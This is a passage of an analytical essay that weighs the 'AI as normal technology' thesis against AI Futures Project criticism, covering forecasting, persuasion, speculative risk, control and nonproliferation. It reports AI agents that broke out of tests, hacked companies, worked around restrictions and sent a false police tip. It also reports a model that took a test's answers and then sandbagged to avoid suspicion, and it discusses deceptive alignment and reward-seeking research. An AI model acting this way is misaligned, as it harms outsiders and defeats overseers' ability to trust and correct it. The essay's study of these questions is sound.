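The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be human performance. Its members point out that someone making this prediction in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who do better than previous forecasters, and the forecasting site Metaculus has found better ways to combine many people's predictions. They compare the essay's claim to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour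 and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Still, they think Kapoor and Narayanan chose their example well, and that forecasting may not have much room for improvement.

The forecasting record has changed quickly since the essay appeared. Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the bots relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

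| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points per question is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

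AI agents have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, with the summer Cup still under way, they held five of the top ten places, including first. This is weaker evidence than the team comparison, though it looks worse for the prediction. De Neufville calls such tournaments "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests, despite working with a company whose AI came third in the spring Cup. Scott Alexander (2026) is more confident. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he believes a startup founder who described an AI turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. But founders have an incentive to publicise their best results, and a trading program can make money by reacting to news faster than other people.

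Read literally, the prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with a strong team of humans but has not meaningfully outperformed it, though neither contest was limited to geopolitics. Kapoor and Narayanan should expect a tie if people are near the limit, because AI would catch up and then stop. But the scores would look the same at this point if they are wrong and AI is on its way to surpassing people. The small improvement between spring and summer is well within the noise, so it can't be used to decide between these possibilities, but a few more seasons of results might be enough.

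De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, gives a reason to expect further gains. An AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, an agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs. Information like this could shrink the supposedly irreducible part of the error. Kapoor and Narayanan also seem to define speed too narrowly, since a forecaster who can read everything relevant before the deadline has a large advantage, even though forecasting an election doesn't require quick reflexes.

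Top forecasters already use AI for research, so a contest between "humans" and "bots" is partly a contest between people with AI and AI alone. De Neufville thinks the open question is how much human supervision still adds. Neither kind of forecaster is good at everything. Just before Alpöge's announcement, when Alpöge already had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Metaculus users expected one in about 2035, Mowshowitz reports, and Claude put the chance of one within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

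### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because a persuasive enough AI could get access by asking for it. This prediction is also harder to test, and the words "against their own self-interest" rule out the easiest tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain this with an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, the researchers only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, being persuaded had a small cost, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. But people often give to charity because they want to, so Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such tests show much about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

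A donation test could still bear on the reasoning behind the prediction. If an AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers could, that would suggest that human performance at persuasion is not near the limit in general. It wouldn't refute the prediction, because the donors might be glad to give. But Kapoor and Narayanan would then need a separate reason to think that people resist much more strongly when their own interests are at stake. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the irreducible-error argument.

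The AI Futures Project doubts that human persuaders are near any limit. Its members ask whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted people as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. They are right that the best persuaders so far may not be the best possible, but their example doesn't show how much better an AI could be. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. An AI might be more persuasive than humans just because it never tires of asking.

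A direct test would mean trying to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics board is likely to approve. The wording may also leave out the cases that matter most. An employee who gives a password to an AI system posing as a colleague with an urgent problem thinks they are being helpful. The AI only has to convince the employee that it is a colleague, and doesn't have to overcome their self-interest.

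## Why does Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI already acts against the people it works for in small ways, as when a chatbot gives toxic replies. But they call the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster that nobody intended, speculative.

In Kapoor and Narayanan's narrow sense of the word, a risk is speculative when it might turn out to be zero and further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was such a risk. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Unless someone intervened, the real chance was either 0% or 100%, and the 2% only reflected how imprecise the measurements were. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense. If an analyst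 puts its risk over the next decade at 10%, that number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation probably won't settle it.

Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the case for it relies on assumptions about how AI systems work and how people deploy them. A speculative risk can still be large, but researchers can test these assumptions, and if they are false there may be nothing to fear.

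### From paperclips to deception

The best-known thought experiment about misalignment is the paperclip maximizer. Someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the order literally, works out that power would help it make more, and eventually turns the resources people need to survive into paperclips.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nobody would trust a system that follows instructions too literally with enough responsibility to cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone asks a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so they would discover the problem early.

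The AI Futures Project replies that real companies are less careful. In July 2025, the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, with instructions to avoid political correctness. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

This example partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because the fault showed up while Grok was only a chatbot, and the company withdrew it. But their argument also requires such failures to reduce people's trust in the system, and this one hardly seems to have done so.

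A bigger problem for early tests is deceptive alignment, where a system appears aligned during testing and acts harmfully once it has enough power. A deceptive robot would stop at every red light, pay for the paperclips and earn a promotion. Passing easy tests is good evidence that an AI isn't over-literal, but much weaker evidence that it isn't deceptive.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for three reasons. Better AI makes deception easier to detect. Developers can examine the inside of a model, although how much this helps depends on the model's design and how much they invest in understanding it. And if a deceptive system gets past its developers, it still faces all the protections in the outside world.

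### COVID-19 and the meaning of "speculative"

The AI Futures Project argues that the speculative category is incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of each event, nuclear war or AI catastrophe, at either 0% or 100%. The AI Futures Project concludes that the two differ only in degree.

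The wide range of forecasts doesn't refute the definition, because forecasters can disagree about the size of a risk while agreeing that it isn't zero. The range is a better reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's separate claim that estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They say such estimates are based on neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model. But forecasters of nuclear war have only one nuclear conflict to go on, and governments still plan for another.

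The AI Futures Project also objects that the category would have misled policymakers about COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" saw the virus spreading quickly in Wuhan and extrapolated to a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst scenarios unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very fast. The project compares Kapoor and Narayanan to the base-raters, who could have objected that forecasting a pandemic required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well outside China.

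By the essay's definition, COVID-19 was a speculative risk at that point, like YR4, for someone who thought the virus might not spread well in other countries. For that person, the risk of a global pandemic could have been zero, and further observation would show whether it was. But astronomers had seven years before YR4's possible impact, so they could wait for better measurements. With COVID-19, much of the decisive evidence came from the outbreaks themselves, and anyone who waited for it lost the time when preparation would have helped most. The definition does not depend on whether the answer will arrive in time.

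It also doesn't change the size of the risk today. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind some catastrophe are true, and a 50% chance of the catastrophe if they are. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Someone who has to act now should worry about it as much as any other 5% risk of equal harm. Research is especially valuable here because it could change the figure to 0% or 50%, but that doesn't justify delaying precautions.

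Kapoor and Narayanan could accept all of this. Their essay doesn't explicitly recommend neglecting speculative risks, and the AI Futures Project admits that this advice is its own interpretation. The essay calls for more research on risks and for measures that limit the damage from unexpected shocks. In a pandemic, those might include spare hospital beds and the capacity to make tests quickly, which both of Cowen's schools could have supported. The dispute is about burdensome restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a liberal state should limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

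### Can ordinary security stop an extraordinary adversary?

Kapoor and Narayanan want the main defences against both misuse and misalignment to be "downstream" of the model, where AI acts on the world. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training help protect people from fraud, and would do so even if the AI itself were committing it.

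For safeguards closer to the AI system, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on control, including fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. They expect the market to reward companies that use it. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most careful company and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit that the market worked less well for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm back to a product, and that a very powerful company might do catastrophic damage before going out of business.

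The AI Futures Project explains its doubts about controlling highly capable AI with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password is probably enough to stop ordinary criminals, but nothing is enough to stop Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Governments that face such adversaries also check that their own agents aren't working for the enemy, which is the equivalent of alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are proposing the equivalent of better passwords, and that it would be safer to make sure the AI isn't an adversary.

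The analogy identifies a real weakness, because ordinary security assumes that people know which parts of their own system they can trust. But Mossad is dangerous because it has money, staff and a state behind it, and Kapoor and Narayanan's plan is to keep AI from getting anything comparable. Spy agencies also guard against disloyalty by restricting what each officer knows, so that one traitor can't reveal everything. The analogy is decisive only if an AI could acquire Mossad's resources despite such limits, which depends partly on whether people using AI can keep up with such a system.

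### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of AI agents during testing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test graded them. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) reports that a UN-mandated panel called the incident an early warning of one route to loss of control. Google later announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, according to a timeline in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026).

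*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses four similar incidents that Anthropic found. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to real systems. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in another test, so the same excuse doesn't apply. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests of Anthropic's models, the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that come with released models.

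In October, Anthropic described milder cases from evaluations and its internal use in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Among other things, Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

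A control that detects an incident after two months can help people learn from it but can't stop it. Anthropic's search for the more serious incidents had a similar problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which it discovered only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Auditing can evidently work at that scale, but in this case it caught the incident seven months after it happened.

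Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents mainly as a security problem, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, likewise blames faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Anthropic itself, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blames both poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

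These agents' willingness to do harm for a narrow task is uncomfortably close to the paperclip story. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected agents that single-mindedly pursued one goal to be more ineffective than dangerous, but these agents hacked into real companies. They did fail during testing, as the robot in the paperclip example would have, but the tests themselves harmed outsiders.

Kapoor and Narayanan came to think that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". The last admission weakens their prediction about markets, since the companies involved had plenty of money and expertise and still neglected known methods. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents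 do. They also want standards for how the companies govern themselves, and more investment in control, which they don't consider a solved problem.

They believe the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because people noticed the agents' misbehaviour long before the agents could do serious harm. The agents were also bad at hiding what they had done. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a five-level warning scale for loss of control, starting at Level 0. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the incidents at Level 2, which IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines as isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. That fits a gradual increase in danger. However, this evidence would not include any agents that hid their misbehaviour well.

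Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more pessimistic. Millar paraphrases him as thinking that AI is already misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe but not yet capable enough.

### What good behaviour in tests can show

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often gives the rewards. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which the model learned by watching it.

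Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

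| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the numbers don't measure how often a released model would behave this way, but they illustrate how a model could be honest in every test for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as the extreme case of this problem. They also cite an incident in which a Claude Mythos model obtained a test's answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

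This counts against the argument that systems will have to earn trust in minor tasks, since a model that has learned to please graders would earn it easily. Monitoring might still restrain such a model, but only where it expects to be checked and would lose something if caught. But researchers did detect the problem and measure its growth, as Kapoor and Narayanan would hope if deception is an engineering problem.

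Safety training may not fix misalignment. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kapoor and Narayanan can cite this to support their existing recommendation to put additional funding into control, but it can also give their critics, who don't expect control to last, more reason to worry.

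Research like this was meant to test the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment. Experiments now support one of them, that a model can look aligned while pursuing a different goal. Nobody has shown that such a model would try to take power on a large scale or that people would be unable to stop it.

### Resilience or restriction?

One response to the risk of catastrophic misalignment is nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI. Governments could license developers, restrict chip exports or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI might escape human control, it seems sensible for only a few companies to build it, under close government supervision.

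Kapoor and Narayanan think this would make people less safe. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. In May 2026, they estimated that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions could gain a few months at most. Gaining more time would require governments to control more and more of what people can build and publish.

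If AI were kept scarce, society would depend on a handful of models, and a flaw in one could affect every product built on it. Computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in this way in the 2000s. If someone stole a powerful model or its alignment failed, people who had relied on scarcity would have few other defences. Fewer independent researchers could study the best models, and defenders could lose tools they need. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have for years been better than humans at finding software flaws, and that free access to these programs helped defenders.

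They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They say most such measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help no matter what AI turns out to be. But they concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that others, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. How cautious to be depends on how likely the speculative risk is, which they decline to estimate.

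The AI Futures Project supports many of the uncontroversial measures, but doubts that spreading powerful AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis. Its members point out that a government could tighten financial sanctions after a terrorist attack more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also say they don't want to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone, because they expect the companies to build dangerous systems first. They favor rules for those companies and treaties between countries, which they think would also reduce the concentration of power.

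Other critics accept the policy but reject the reasoning. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* calls it deeply wrong to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. But it argues that because AI is not a normal technology, defensive work should not slow down while adversaries improve their attacks.

That argument depends on defenders being able to trust their own AI. The AI Futures Project warns that if the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned, they might make a deal instead of fighting. This is a serious objection to relying on AI for defence, but a weaker one to resilience in general, since a hospital that keeps offline backups of its records doesn't have to trust anyone's AI to restore them.
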